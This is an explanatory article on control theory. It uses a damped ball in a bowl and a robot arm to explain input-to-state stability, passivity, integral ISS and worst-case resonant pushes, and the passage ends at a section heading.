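# Why damped passive systems can be input-to-state stable, and what separates them from optimizers

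## What do "input-to-state stable" and "passive" mean?

Input-to-state stability limits how far disturbances can drive a system from its target, and passivity limits how much energy the surroundings can draw out of it. Both terms come from control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that studies how systems respond to outside influences, and they describe the robustness of a ball in a bowl. Wherever the ball is released on the inner surface, friction brings it to rest at the bottom. It rolls back after a nudge, and under a steady push it settles a little to one side, then returns when the push ends. The ball therefore seems to fit one natural account of an optimizer, as a system that reaches a target state from many starting points and still reaches it when disturbed. Yet the ball has no goal, no sensor and no part that corrects errors, and few people would call it an optimizer.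 Either it is one after all or the account leaves something out, and knowing exactly what kind of robustness the ball has helps to settle which.

### The ball as an equation

Close to the bottom, a round bowl has nearly the shape of a parabola, and gravity pulls the ball back with a force proportional to its distance from the lowest point. If friction is proportional to speed, Newton's second law gives

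m x'' + c x' + k x = d(t).

Here x is the ball's horizontal distance from the lowest point, positive on one side and negative on the other, x' is its velocity and x'' is its acceleration. The mass is m, but for a solid ball that rolls without slipping, m is seven fifths of the true mass because the ball also has to spin. The stiffness k is the restoring force per metre of displacement, and it is larger for steeper bowls. The damping coefficient c is the friction force per unit of speed. The disturbance d(t) on the right-hand side is an outside force that may vary with time in any way.

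The equation describes only small motions. A real bowl has a rim, and a hard enough push sends the ball over it. So a result that holds in the model for pushes of any size holds for the real ball only while the pushes stay small.

The state of the system is the pair z = (x, x'), the ball's position and velocity. Together with the future pushes, the state determines what the ball will do next. Position alone is not enough, because a ball at the lowest point may be lying still or passing through at speed. The target is z = (0, 0), where the ball is at rest at the bottom, and |z| is the state's distance from that target.

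### Stability with and without disturbances

Suppose first that nobody pushes. The classical theory of this case goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov in 1892, and its central notion, global asymptotic stability, amounts to a single inequality:

|z(t)| ≤ β(|z(0)|, t) for every starting state and every later time t.

The function β takes two numbers, the initial distance from the target and the time elapsed, and returns an upper bound on the current distance. It must be zero when the initial distance is zero, grow continuously with that distance, and approach zero over time for any fixed start. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, identifies two requirements in this formula. First, the value of β at time zero limits the overshoot, so a small displacement cannot lead to a huge excursion. Second, the state must eventually approach the target, because β decays to zero.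 A ball in a frictionless bowl meets only the first requirement, since it keeps swinging forever without going much further than it started.

One might hope that a system which settles when left alone would also stay in bounds under bounded pushes. For linear systems, whose equations contain the state and the disturbance only in proportion, it does. For others it may not, and Sontag's example is very small:

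x' = −x + (x² + 1) d.

With d = 0, the equation is x' = −x, which is stable, and every solution decays exponentially to zero. With a constant d = 1, the right-hand side becomes x² − x + 1, which is positive for every x, so the state keeps increasing. Starting from zero, it reaches infinity after about 2.4 units of time. Even a disturbance that decays to zero can make the state grow without limit. For example, if d(t) = 1/√(2t + 2) and the state starts at √2, the solution is x(t) = √(2t + 2).

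Input-to-state stability (ISS) excludes such behaviour by adding a second term to the inequality:

|z(t)| ≤ β(|z(0)|, t) + γ(largest |d|),

where "largest |d|" means the greatest size the disturbance has had up to time t. The function γ is the gain. It is zero when there is no disturbance, it increases continuously and without limit, and it turns the size of the largest push into a bound on the eventual deviation. The first term belongs to the past and fades. The second lasts as long as the pushes may last. A single pair of functions has to serve for every starting state and every course the disturbance might take, including one that an adversary picks to do the most harm.

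A ball in honey shows the two functions at work. There the drag so outweighs the inertia that one can drop the term m x'', and position alone makes up the state. The estimate then reads

|x(t)| ≤ |x(0)| e^(−kt/c) + (largest |d|)/k.

Suppose the stiffness is 10 newtons per metre, the damping coefficient is 20 newton-seconds per metre, the ball starts 30 centimetres from the bottom, and the pushes never exceed 1 newton. After ten seconds, the starting position contributes about 2 millimetres to the bound and the pushes contribute 10 centimetres. A steady push of 1 newton would in fact hold the ball 10 centimetres from the bottom. In ordinary air, inertia may make the ball swing back and forth before it settles, but with friction its motion still satisfies a bound of the same form.

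If the disturbance stops, we can measure time from that moment. The second term is then zero and the first fades, so the state returns to the target. Without disturbances, ISS is therefore Lyapunov's kind of stability. ISS adds the gain. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* reports a theorem he proved with Yuan Wang that a system is ISS exactly when it is stable without disturbances and has some gain that limits its deviation in the long run.

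Sontag stresses that ISS requires only that some β and γ exist, whatever their exact values. He starts from the principle that a notion of stability should survive a change of variables, even a nonlinear one. Rewriting the ordinary estimate for linear systems in new variables turns its constant factors into functions, and the result is the ISS inequality. The choice of units therefore doesn't affect whether a system is ISS, even though |z| mixes metres with metres per second. Different units change β and γ, but not whether they exist. However, ISS doesn't distinguish systems by how strongly they respond to a disturbance. A bowl so shallow that a push of 1 newton moves the ball 100 metres meets the definition as fully as a steep one.

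The inequality also doesn't specify how the system keeps its state in bounds. Sontag's essay for general readers, *Nonlinear systems, Lyapunov stability, and Input to State Stability*, describes control as sensing what happens, comparing it with what one wants, and adjusting. But its example of stability is a pendulum, which swings back to its lowest point without doing any of these things. ISS classifies systems by their behaviour, so a pendulum in air and an aircraft on autopilot can both be ISS.

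### The problem Sontag was solving

Sontag introduced ISS in 1989 in *Smooth Stabilization Implies Coprime Factorization*. At the time, control theory had two ideas of stability that did not fit together well. Lyapunov's described a system's internal state and did not account for inputs. The other, developed by George Zames and others since the mid-1960s, treated a system as an operator that turns one signal into another. It called the system stable if bounded inputs gave bounded outputs, usually without regard to the system's initial state. In a lecture published by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021), Sontag presents ISS as a way to combine features of both. The β term comes from Lyapunov's idea, and the γ term is a nonlinear version of Zames' gain.

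The explosive equation above can result from a textbook control design. Suppose a machine obeys x' = x + (x² + 1)u, where u is the control. The obvious design is u = −2x/(x² + 1), which cancels the factor x² + 1 and leaves x' = −x. If a disturbance d is added to the control, the equation becomes x' = −x + (x² + 1)d, and a constant d can make x blow up. Subtracting a further x from the control gives x' = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d instead. When |x| is large, the cubic term outweighs (x² + 1)d for any bounded d, so the system is ISS. The 1989 paper showed that whenever a smooth feedback can stabilize the undisturbed system, a smooth feedback can also make it input-to-state stable.

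### Storage, supply and the port

To define passivity, we track the energy of the same ball. A port is a place where a system exchanges energy with its surroundings. In a mechanical system, a port has a force and the velocity of the point where the force acts, and their product is power. The ball's port is where the finger touches it. The force there is d and the velocity is x', so the finger delivers energy at the rate d·x'. This rate is positive when the finger pushes the ball in the direction it is moving and negative when the finger pushes against the motion, in which case energy flows from the ball into the hand. Electrical circuits also have ports, with voltage and current in place of force and velocity.

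Jan Willems made a general theory out of this bookkeeping in a two-part article, *Dissipative Dynamical Systems*, which appeared in 1972, as van der Schaft (2022) recounts in *Introduction to Jan C. Willems', 'Dissipative Dynamical Systems, Part I'*. The theory needs two ingredients. The supply rate, w, is the rate at which the surroundings feed some quantity into the system, and the storage function, V, is a non-negative function of the state that plays the part of the amount stored. A system is dissipative with respect to w if it has a storage function for which

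V(z(t₂)) − V(z(t₁)) ≤ ∫ w dt, integrated from t₁ to t₂,

for every starting state, every input and every pair of times with t₂ later than t₁. This is the dissipation inequality. In words, the store never rises by more than the surroundings have supplied. Whatever they supplied beyond the rise has gone missing inside the system, as heat for instance, and the amount that goes missing is never negative.

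A passive system is one that is dissipative when the supply rate is force times velocity at the port. For the ball the natural store is its mechanical energy, V = ½ m x'² + ½ k x², kinetic plus potential, and the equation of motion gives

dV/dt = d·x' − c x'².

The ball's stored energy changes at the rate the finger supplies energy minus c x'², the rate at which friction removes it. Since c x'² cannot be negative, the stored energy never grows faster than the finger supplies it, so the ball is passive. Whether a system is dissipative depends on the supply rate chosen. For example, the ball is not dissipative with respect to force times position, which is not a power.

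The store must be non-negative because, without a lower bound, one could not conclude that the energy available from the system is limited, as Willems (2007) explains in *Dissipative Dynamical Systems*, a later tutorial with the same title as the original. A planet circling the sun has no such bound in the usual model, because its potential energy falls without limit as it gets closer, and Willems uses a weaker term, cyclo-dissipative, for systems of that sort. The available storage of a state is the most energy that anyone could extract through the port by starting there and pushing or pulling in the best possible way. *Dissipativity, reciprocity and passive network synthesis* (Hughes and Branford, 2021) restates Willems' theorem that a system is dissipative if and only if this amount is finite for every state. A ball at rest 30 centimetres up the side of the bowl with stiffness 10 holds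 0.45 joules. Letting the ball down very slowly recovers nearly all of this energy, because little is lost to friction, but no way of pushing or pulling can extract more than 0.45 joules.

ISS does not imply passivity, because a machine with a power supply can be ISS without staying within any such limit. For example, a motor running on mains power can hold an object near a chosen point well enough to be ISS, and still pump energy out through the port for as long as someone moves the object in the right rhythm.

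Willems, like Sontag, wanted to extend Lyapunov's method to systems with outside inputs. The method relies on finding a quantity that never increases as an isolated system runs. Sontag's essay compares it to a ball rolling downhill, though for an actual ball in a bowl the quantity has to be the total energy, because the ball's height rises again as it climbs the far side. An outside push can raise the energy, and the dissipation inequality limits by how much. With no supply, the inequality reduces to Lyapunov's condition. Hughes and Branford describe how the 1972 papers brought together results on electrical networks, optimal control and the stability of connected systems, which Kalman, Popov, Yakubovich and others had obtained separately. Much of the appeal lay in how the theory handles connected systems. When dissipative systems are joined so that the connection neither adds nor removes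 any of the stored quantity, the whole is dissipative and its store is the sum of the parts' stores.

### Dissipative does not mean damped

In ordinary physics, a dissipative system loses energy. Willems' inequality allows a loss but does not require one. When c = 0, the energy balance becomes dV/dt = d·x', and no energy is lost. Hughes and Branford, following the 1972 text, call such a system lossless, and Willems calls it conservative in the lecture *Dissipative Systems*. It still satisfies the inequality, so a frictionless ball is passive, as is a ball in honey.

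However, it is not ISS, because without input it swings forever and no fading β can bound its motion. Willems' stability theorem guarantees only that, under mild conditions, a state of least storage is a stable equilibrium, and the system need not converge to it.

One can put the difference between the two properties in Willems' own terms. Sontag and Wang proved in 1995 that a system is ISS exactly when it has a smooth storage function, zero only at the target and growing without limit away from it, that obeys

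dV/dt ≤ σ(|d|) − α(|z|),

where σ and α are functions of the same type as the gain. ISS is thus a kind of dissipativity with a special supply rate. When the push stops, that supply rate is negative everywhere except at the target, and the store has to fall. The passive supply rate d·x' is merely zero when the push stops, and the store may stay where it is. Friction helps, but the loss c x'² depends on velocity alone. At the top of each swing the ball is momentarily still and loses nothing, however far from the bottom it may be, so the ball's energy does not satisfy the ISS inequality as it stands.

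## Why does a ball in a bowl with friction pass the test?

A ball in a parabolic bowl is input-to-state stable because the wall pushes back harder the further out the ball goes, while friction wears down the motion that past pushes have left. Turning this into a proof takes one step more than one might expect. Let v stand for the ball's velocity x', and E for its mechanical energy, ½ m v² + ½ k x². The energy balance from the previous section is then

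dE/dt = d·v − c v².

When nobody pushes the ball, its energy never rises, and it falls whenever the ball moves. The energy stops falling for an instant at the top of each swing, but the ball cannot stay there because the wall pushes it back down. Celledoni and Høiseth (2017) state the general theorem behind this reasoning in *Energy-Preserving and Passivity-Consistent Numerical Discretization of Port-Hamiltonian Systems*. A passive system that loses no energy on its own, with damping added at its port, will settle at its target from every starting state if its energy has its minimum there and grows without limit further out, and if the system cannot keep its port velocity at zero anywhere else. The ball meets these conditions because its energy grows with the square of its distance from the bottom, and the bottom is the only place where it can stay still.

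The theorem has no term for pushes, however, and the energy balance alone is not enough to add one. If the pushes never exceed D, the right-hand side can be as large as D²/(4c), which happens when the ball moves with the push at speed D/(2c). The balance therefore allows the ball to creep outward at that speed forever, gaining energy. This cannot happen in a parabolic bowl, because the wall soon pushes back harder than D, but the balance alone does not show this. The omission matters because bounded pushes can make some damped passive systems move away without limit, including balls in certain flatter bowls and a robot arm that Sontag describes.

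### A store that also falls at the top of the swing

Since friction acts only on motion, the energy balance has no decay term in position. The standard fix is to add a multiple of the product x·v to the energy. This product is positive when the ball moves outward and negative when it moves inward. At the top of an undisturbed swing, where v is zero, the product falls at the rate (k/m)x², so the new quantity decreases even though the energy is momentarily constant. While the ball is moving, the product also adds a v² term to the rate of change, which friction must outweigh.

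Take m = c = k = 1, so that v' = −x − v + d, and let

V = ½ v² + ¾ x² + ½ x v.

The coefficient of x² is ¾ instead of ½ because the extra quarter cancels a leftover term in x·v. Differentiating gives

dV/dt = v v' + (3/2) x v + ½ v² + ½ x v' = −½ (x² + v²) + d (v + ½ x).

Without a push, V now falls everywhere except at the target. To deal with the push, note that (½ v − d)² cannot be negative, so d·v is at most ¼ v² + d². In the same way ½ d·x is at most ¼ x² + ¼ d². Putting both estimates in leaves

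dV/dt ≤ −¼ (x² + v²) + (5/4) d².

This inequality is the heart of the proof. With pushes no larger than D, V must fall whenever the state is further than √5 D, or about 2.24 D, from the target. The curves of equal V are tilted ellipses, about 1.62 times as long as they are wide, so a state can drift somewhat beyond 2.24 D without V rising. Multiplying the two numbers gives the final bound of about 3.6 D. More precisely, V lies between 0.345 |z|² and 0.905 |z|², and the inequality turns into

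|z(t)| ≤ 1.62 |z(0)| e^(−0.138 t) + 3.62 (largest |d|).

That is the ISS estimate, with an explicit β and gain. Both are conservative. The ball's free swings shrink like e^(−0.5 t), a decay rate more than three times the one in β.

The same construction works for any positive mass, stiffness and friction. Add ε(m x v + ½ c x²) to the energy, where ε is a positive number smaller than c/m, and the result is a valid storage function with

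dV/dt = −(c − εm) v² − εk x² + d (v + εx).

When ε is above zero, the cross term makes the position decay too, but it also adds εm v², which offsets part of the friction's effect on velocity. Friction can outweigh this added term only if εm is less than c, so no positive ε works without friction.

### The worst possible push

A constant push D displaces the ball by D/k once it has settled, which is D when k = 1, compared with the bound of 3.6 D. An adversary who times the pushes can move the ball farther than a constant push does.

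Because the equation is linear, the effects of separate pushes add up. A short kick sets the ball swinging, and the swing dies away. A kick delivered s seconds ago, with a force of one newton for a very short time, contributes to the present displacement in proportion to

h(s) = e^(−cs/2m) sin(ωs) / (mω), with ω = √(k/m − c²/4m²).

A kick to the right displaces the ball to the right for the first half of the swing that follows, and to the left for the second half. To get the ball as far right as possible at a chosen moment, one must push right at each earlier time if h is positive for the time remaining, and left if it is negative. The push therefore changes sign in the same pattern as the ball's decaying swing, reversed in time. *Sharp ultimate velocity bounds* (Ghisi, Giraudo and colleagues, 2020) uses this construction to find the greatest possible speed, and it also gives the greatest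 displacement.

The total is a geometric series. Let ζ = c/(2√(mk)), the damping ratio, which compares the friction with the amount that would just prevent swinging. Each half-swing is smaller than the one before by the factor

r = exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)).

The first half-swing of h encloses an area of (1 + r)/k, and each later one encloses r times as much as its predecessor. Under a constant push the contributions alternate in sign, and (1 + r)(1 − r + r² − …)/k comes to exactly 1/k. Under the worst push they all have the same sign. The displacement is then

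(D/k)(1 + r)/(1 − r) = (D/k) coth(πζ / (2√(1 − ζ²))),

where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent, a function that is close to 1 for large arguments and grows without limit as its argument approaches zero. With m = k = 1 this gives 1.39 D/k for c = 1 and 12.7 D/k for c = 0.1. In the previous section's bowl, where a push of 1 newton holds the ball 10 centimetres from the bottom, the same damping ratios would let well-timed pushes of 1 newton drive it about 14 centimetres or 1.3 metres away. If friction is strong enough to stop the swinging altogether, meaning c is at least 2√(mk), h never changes sign. Timing then gains nothing, and the worst displacement is D/k.

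The worst push always acts in the direction of the ball's motion, as when someone pushes a child on a swing. The energy balance suggests this, because d·v is greatest when d has the sign of v. *On the Nyquist Criterion and the Scaled Relative Graph for SISO systems* (2025) applies this rule to a bowl that steepens faster than a parabola. For the parabolic bowl, Andrievsky proved in *Computation of the Excitability Index for Linear Oscillators* that taking the most energy at each instant also gives the most in the long run. This needed proof because taking less energy now might allow a larger gain later. The worst push for the parabolic bowl is a square wave that reverses at the end of every half-swing. A sine-wave push of the same peak size moves the ball less far, to about 10 D/k at most for c = 0.1, mostly because a square wave of height D contains a sine wave of height 4D/π at the same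 frequency. Ghisi and colleagues note that the reversals need not be abrupt, because smooth pushes that imitate the square wave come as close to the worst case as one likes.

These figures concern position alone, whereas the 3.6 D limits position and velocity together. *Bulgakov problem of the accumulation of perturbations* (Bugrov, 2011) examines how far a bounded push can move the whole state of a linear system from the target by a given time. For the ball with m = c = k = 1, the greatest distance in the long run is about 1.46 D, reached when the ball is 1.06 D from the bottom and heading back at speed D. At that speed, friction removes energy exactly as fast as the push supplies it. The bound from the storage function is therefore about two and a half times the true worst case.

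The storage function is still useful because the exact formula depends on adding up the effects of separate kicks, which works only for linear systems. Ghisi and colleagues recall two older bounds that hold for a ball of unit mass in any bowl, parabolic or not, whose stiffness is at least k everywhere. W. S. Loud derived the first from the geometry of the motion in the plane of position and velocity. More than fifty years later, other mathematicians improved on it with energy estimates like those used above. The table gives the eventual displacement as a multiple of D/k, for m = k = 1.

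| | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant push, parabolic bowl | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best sine-wave push, parabolic bowl | 1 | 1.15 | 10.0 |
| Worst push, parabolic bowl | 1 | 1.39 | 12.7 |
| Energy bound, any bowl at least as stiff | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Loud's bound, any bowl at least as stiff | 2 | 5 | 41 |

The energy bound is never far above the exact value, and it covers many bowls for which nobody can write down the ball's motion. With the V above and c = 1, it limits the position to about 2.7 D. A better storage function would lower this bound, but any finite bound is enough for ISS.

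### Resonance without friction

As c shrinks, r approaches 1 and each half-swing is closer in size to the one before. For light friction, the worst displacement is roughly 4D√(mk)/(πck), so halving the friction doubles it. At c = 0, the series has no finite sum. A ball that starts at rest and is always pushed in its direction of motion gains 2D/k in amplitude with every half-swing.

Without friction, any push, however small, can make the ball's swings grow without limit if it reverses at the right times. Suppose the stiffness is 10 newtons per metre and the push is 0.01 newtons, about the weight of a gram. A steady push would make the ball swing between the bottom and a point 2 millimetres away. If the push instead reverses at the end of each half-swing, it adds 2 millimetres to the amplitude every time, and after 500 half-swings the ball is swinging a metre to each side. A real ball would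 be over the rim by then, but in the model the amplitude keeps growing. No gain function exists, because a gain would have to set a finite bound on the deviation that a 0.01-newton push can cause. When the pushing stops, the ball keeps swinging at the amplitude it has reached.

The growing swing is consistent with passivity because the ball's energy is exactly what the finger supplied through the port. Passivity limits how much energy the surroundings can take out of the system, but not how much they can put in.

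### ISS as a kind of dissipativity

The inequality that proved the ball's stability has the form the previous section quoted from Sontag and Wang. With σ(|d|) = (5/4) d² and α(|z|) = ¼ |z|², it reads

dV/dt ≤ σ(|d|) − α(|z|).

The right-hand side is a supply rate in Willems' sense if we count the whole state as something the surroundings can observe. The easier half of the equivalence theorem in Sontag and Wang's *On characterizations of the input-to-state stability property* (1995) derives the bound on the state from V, and it is all we needed for the ball. The harder half shows that every ISS system has a suitable V, but it doesn't give a method for finding one.

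Sontag sketches the harder half of the proof, which shows that every ISS system has a storage function. If the push always stays small compared with the current state, the gain term in the ISS estimate cannot keep the state from shrinking to zero. An ISS system therefore tolerates a family of disturbances that grow with its distance from the target. A theorem about systems that are stable under every disturbance in such a family then yields a storage function, after a small modification. Sontag's lecture *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior* presents tolerance of such disturbances as another property exactly equivalent to ISS. If m = c = k = 1, a force of up to 0.44 |z| cannot stop the ball from settling, whatever its timing, because ¼ |z|² then always exceeds (5/4) d².

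The ball thus has two storage functions, each with its own supply rate. The supply rate for the mechanical energy is d·v, which is negative when the finger brakes the ball. The supply rate for V, which is not a physical energy, ignores the push's direction, so braking and accelerating pushes of the same size count equally.

Passivity and ISS also carry over to combined systems in different ways. When passive systems are connected, their storage functions add. ISS carries over to systems in series, where one drives the next. For example, if a motor pushes a second ball with a force equal to the first ball's displacement, again with all constants equal to 1, the pair has a storage function equal to the second ball's V plus six times the first ball's V. This works because six times the first ball's decay outweighs what its movement adds to the second ball's V. A long chain of such balls still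 passes the test, although the gain may become large along the chain.

### What the bowl does and what friction does

In the general formula for dV/dt, the term εk x² makes the position decay and the term (c − εm) v² makes the velocity decay. Both terms can be positive only if there is friction, because ε has to lie between 0 and c/m. The first term also requires a bowl, so that k is positive.

On a level table, where k = 0, friction brings the ball to rest, but it can rest anywhere. Under a constant push D, its speed approaches D/c, and it keeps moving away for as long as the push continues. Where it finally stops depends on every push it has had. The bowl gives the ball a target because an undisturbed ball can rest at only one position in it. The bowl also sets the displacement under a steady push, which is D/k and does not depend on friction.

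A bowl alone makes the ball turn back, but not settle. Friction makes the effect of past pushes fade, which prevents the endless buildup that occurs in resonance. If the ball swings, its amplitude falls like e^(−ct/2m), a rate that does not depend on the steepness of the bowl. The greatest speed that pushes can maintain is also almost independent of steepness, and Ghisi and colleagues show that it always lies between about 1.27 D/c and 2 D/c.

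More friction makes an old displacement fade faster only up to a point. Once c reaches 2√(mk), the ball no longer swings, and its worst displacement has fallen to D/k, which further friction cannot reduce. Beyond that point, more friction mainly slows the ball's return. In thick honey, the ball returns at a rate of about k/c, so doubling the friction doubles the time an old displacement takes to disappear.

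## Which damped passive systems fail it?

Some damped passive systems are not input-to-state stable (ISS). A ball rolling with friction in a bowl is passive whatever the bowl's shape, but it is ISS only if the sides keep getting steeper without limit. Other systems fail because they can come to rest in more than one place, or because their own motion can throw them outward.

### How steep the bowl has to become

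Let U(x) be the ball's potential energy at distance x from the bottom, and set the mass to 1. The restoring force is the slope U'(x), and the equation of motion is

x'' + c x' + U'(x) = d(t).

Suppose the force always pulls the ball toward the bottom, so that U'(x) has the same sign as x. The parabolic bowl is the case U'(x) = kx. The ball is then ISS if and only if the size of U'(x) grows without limit as x goes to infinity in both directions.

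A weaker force fails because a bounded push can hold the ball arbitrarily far from the bottom. If the force does not grow without limit on the right, then for some number D there are points arbitrarily far to the right where the force is at most D. A ball that starts at rest at one of these points stays there forever under a constant push that balances the restoring force. Since the β term fades, ISS would require every such point to lie within γ(D) of the bottom, and no finite γ(D) is large enough. Even a bowl that gets steeper overall therefore fails if it has nearly level ledges at ever greater distances.

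For the converse, take the storage function of the previous section and put U in place of the parabola's energy:

V = ½ v² + U(x) + ½ εc x² + ε x v, with ε between 0 and c.

Differentiating gives

dV/dt = −(c − ε) v² − ε x U'(x) + d (v + εx).

The term d·v causes no trouble, because it is at most ½(c − ε)v² + d²/(2(c − ε)). The term εxd needs more care, since it grows with the distance. Together with the decay in position it comes to at most −ε|x|(|U'(x)| − |d|). Where the restoring force is at least twice the push, half of the decay is left over. The force can be weaker than that only within some distance R of the bottom, because it grows without limit, and R shrinks to zero as the push does. Within that distance the push adds at most εR|d|. Hence

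dV/dt ≤ −½(c − ε) v² − ½ε x U'(x) + d²/(2(c − ε)) + εR|d|.

The first two terms decrease V everywhere except at the target, and decrease it faster the further the state is from the target. The last two depend only on the size of the push, so this is the ISS inequality. Engineers call a linear system with one nonlinear force fed back into it a Lurie system, and the ball is a simple example. Teel and Arcak (2002) studied ISS for such systems in *Input-to-state stability for a class of Lurie systems*.

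### Sides that straighten out

A horizontal push can hold a ball on a slope only where the slope equals the push divided by the ball's weight. A funnel with sides at 45 degrees therefore resists horizontal pushes only up to the ball's weight. The restoring force tanh x models such a funnel with a rounded bottom. It is close to x near zero and levels off at 1, so the funnel is nearly parabolic at the bottom and nearly straight further out.

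A constant push of 0.9 moves the resting point to 1.47, 0.99 moves it to 2.65, and 0.999 moves it to 3.80. At a push of 1 there is no resting point, and the ball creeps outward without limit but ever more slowly, its distance growing roughly like the logarithm of time. Under a constant push D above 1, its speed approaches (D − 1)/c. With D = 1.2 and c = 1, the ball ends up climbing at a speed of 0.2. The push then supplies 0.24 units of energy per unit of time, of which friction removes 0.04 and the climb stores 0.2. The energy balance alone could not rule out this steady creep.

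Weaker pushes are harmless, whatever their timing, if they never exceed some limit below 1. The expression −ε|x|(|U'(x)| − |d|) is then still negative when |x| is large, so the proof above still works. In *Combining iISS and ISS With Respect to Small Inputs*, Chaillet, Angeli and Ito (2014) study systems that behave this way. They point out that many practical systems withstand disturbances of reasonable size and diverge only under stronger ones.

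A bowl can do worse than the funnel if its restoring force fades with distance. The force x/(1 + x²) peaks at ½ when x = 1 and then declines. Chaillet and colleagues use it in an equation without inertia, x' = −x/(1 + x²) + d. A constant push of 0.01 moves a ball near the bottom by only about 0.01, but a ball released more than 100 units away never comes back, because the restoring force there is smaller than the push. For any small constant push d, the distance beyond which the ball never returns is just under 1/d. (The paper gives the starting distance as d instead of 1/d, which must be a slip, since a ball released at d settles.) A ball that starts at the bottom never gets near that distance under so weak a push, but the system still fails ISS, which requires a single bound that holds for every starting point.

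### What these bowls keep

All these balls still have a weaker property, integral input-to-state stability (iISS). A system is iISS if its state obeys

α(|z(t)|) ≤ β(|z(0)|, t) + ∫ σ(|d|) ds, integrated from 0 to t,

where α and σ are functions of the same type as the gain. The last term now adds up the disturbance over time, so it can grow forever under a push that never ends. If the accumulated total is finite, the state returns to the target.

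In terms of storage functions, the difference from ISS looks slight. Angeli, Sontag and Wang, in *Further Equivalences and Semiglobal Versions of Integral Input to State Stability*, set the two side by side. Both properties amount to an inequality of the form

dV/dt ≤ σ(|d|) − ρ(|z|).

ISS requires the decay rate ρ to grow without limit as distance from the target increases, while iISS only requires ρ to be positive away from the target, so it may level off or even approach zero at large distances.

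One can often avoid looking for such a V. Sontag reports a theorem that he proved with Angeli and Wang in 2000. It allows the decay to depend on an output, meaning any quantity h(z) computed from the state that is zero at the target. A system is iISS if and only if, for some output, it meets two conditions. It has a storage function, zero only at the target and growing without limit away from it, with

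dV/dt ≤ σ(|d|) − α(|h(z)|),

where α only needs to be positive away from zero. And when nobody disturbs the system, the output cannot stay at zero unless the state approaches the target. If we choose the output that is zero everywhere, the theorem becomes simpler still: a system is iISS exactly when it is stable without disturbances and has a storage function with dV/dt ≤ σ(|d|).

The funnel-shaped bowl passes at once. Its mechanical energy is E = ½v² + ln cosh x, which grows without limit in every direction, and

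dE/dt = d·v − c v² ≤ d²/(4c).

Without pushes the ball settles, since V above then falls everywhere except at the target. So the bowl is iISS, and mechanical energy was enough to show it. Suppose c = 1 and a push of 1.2 acts for 10 units of time on a ball at rest at the bottom. The energy cannot exceed 3.6, so the ball stays within 4.3 units of the bottom. It gets a little over 3 units away and rolls back when the push ends. If the push continues, the bound and the distance both keep growing.

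The energy of some other bowls does not grow without limit, for example when the sides always slope upward but level out so quickly that they never rise above a certain height. For these bowls, W = ln(1 + V) works, with V from the ISS proof. The logarithm divides dV/dt by 1 + V, which grows faster than v + εx, so the push contributes at most a constant times |d| to dW/dt. Every ball whose restoring force always points to the bottom is therefore iISS. How much more pushing it can withstand depends on the restoring force far from the bottom, on whichever side that force is weaker.

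| Restoring force far from the bottom | Example | Pushes that cannot drive the ball off from any start | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows without limit | x | Any bounded push | ISS |
| Levels off at L | tanh x, with L = 1 | Pushes within a fixed limit below L | iISS, and ISS for small pushes |
| Fades to zero | x/(1 + x²) | Only pushes with a finite total | iISS |

Chaillet and colleagues call the middle combination, iISS together with ISS for small inputs, Strong iISS. They require both properties because a system can be ISS for small inputs and still diverge in finite time under larger ones.

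Sontag's system x' = −x + (x² + 1)d settles when undisturbed, but under a constant push of d = 1 its state reaches infinity in finite time. It is therefore not even iISS, because the state of an iISS system may grow without bound but cannot reach infinity in finite time. In Sontag's example, the effect of the push grows as x² while the pull toward the target grows only as x. In the funnel, the push has the same effect everywhere, but the pull stops growing. Stability without disturbances requires only that the pull return the state to the target when nothing opposes it. For ISS, the pull must also outgrow the effect of any bounded push as the distance from the target increases.

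### A robot arm that resonates

A steep restoring force is no guarantee once a system has several coupled motions. The standard counterexample is a robot arm that turns about a pivot by an angle θ, while a hand slides along it at distance r from the pivot. Sontag models the arm as a rod of mass M and length L and the hand as a point of mass m, which gives

(m r² + M L²/3) θ'' + 2 m r r' θ' = τ,

m r'' − m r θ'² = F.

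The motors supply the torque τ and the force F. A common design makes them imitate springs and dampers:

τ = −k₁(θ − θ_d) − c₁ θ', F = −k₂(r − r_d) − c₂ r'.

Here θ_d and r_d are the commanded angle and distance. If the commands are constant, the arm settles where it should. In the equations, the commands act exactly like an outside torque u₁ = k₁θ_d and an outside force u₂ = k₂r_d. If V is the kinetic energy plus the energy ½k₁θ² + ½k₂r² of the imitated springs, then

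dV/dt = u₁θ' + u₂r' − c₁θ'² − c₂r'².

This is the ball's energy balance with two ports, so the controlled arm is a damped passive system with the commands as inputs. But some bounded commands make its state grow without bound. Sontag reports this result from his 2000 paper with Angeli and Wang, and describes the effect as "nonlinear resonance".

Both spring forces grow in proportion to the displacement, so weak springs don't cause the failure. It comes from the second equation. The spring pulls the hand inward with a force k₂r, while the turning of the arm pushes it outward with an apparent force m r θ'², which also grows in proportion to r. When the arm turns at the rate √(k₂/m), the two forces cancel at every distance. When it turns faster, the net force on the hand is outward, however far out the hand already is. A ball in a bowl has no such coupling between its motion and the force that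 returns it to the bottom.

The same design nevertheless works well in practice, a puzzle that Sontag says originally motivated much of the work on iISS. The researchers wanted to state precisely that many commands do no harm, and their theorem lets them do so. With the springs and dampers, dV/dt has a negative term in the velocities and a positive term in the size of the commands. Without commands, the velocities cannot stay at zero unless the springs are at rest too. The arm therefore meets the theorem's conditions with the velocities as the output, so it is iISS.

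A different controller can give the arm full ISS. *Input-to-state stability of PD-controlled robotic systems* (Angeli, 1999) combines an inequality of the same kind, in which the decay depends only on an output, with a detectability condition. This condition bounds the state by a fading effect of its initial value plus amounts set by the largest disturbance and the largest output. Together, the inequality and the condition imply ISS. The arm under the standard controller satisfies the inequality but is not ISS, so it must lack detectability, meaning that modest velocities and commands do not guarantee a modest position. According to Sontag, Angeli's paper illustrates the result on this arm with a nonlinear controller that makes it ISS.

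One way to meet the theorem's conditions is to stiffen the hand's spring by adding a force −k₃r³. The command u₂ then needs an extra k₃r_d³ so that the hand still comes to rest at r_d. If the arm turns no faster than ω, the cubic force exceeds the centrifugal force once r exceeds ω√(m/k₃). Bounds on the velocities and commands then limit how far out the hand can stay. They also limit the angle, because if a large angle lasted, the spring torque k₁θ would build up more angular momentum than the velocities allow. This condition resembles the one on the bowl, but the restoring force must outgrow the arm's own centrifugal force as well as the push.

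### Rims and pendulums

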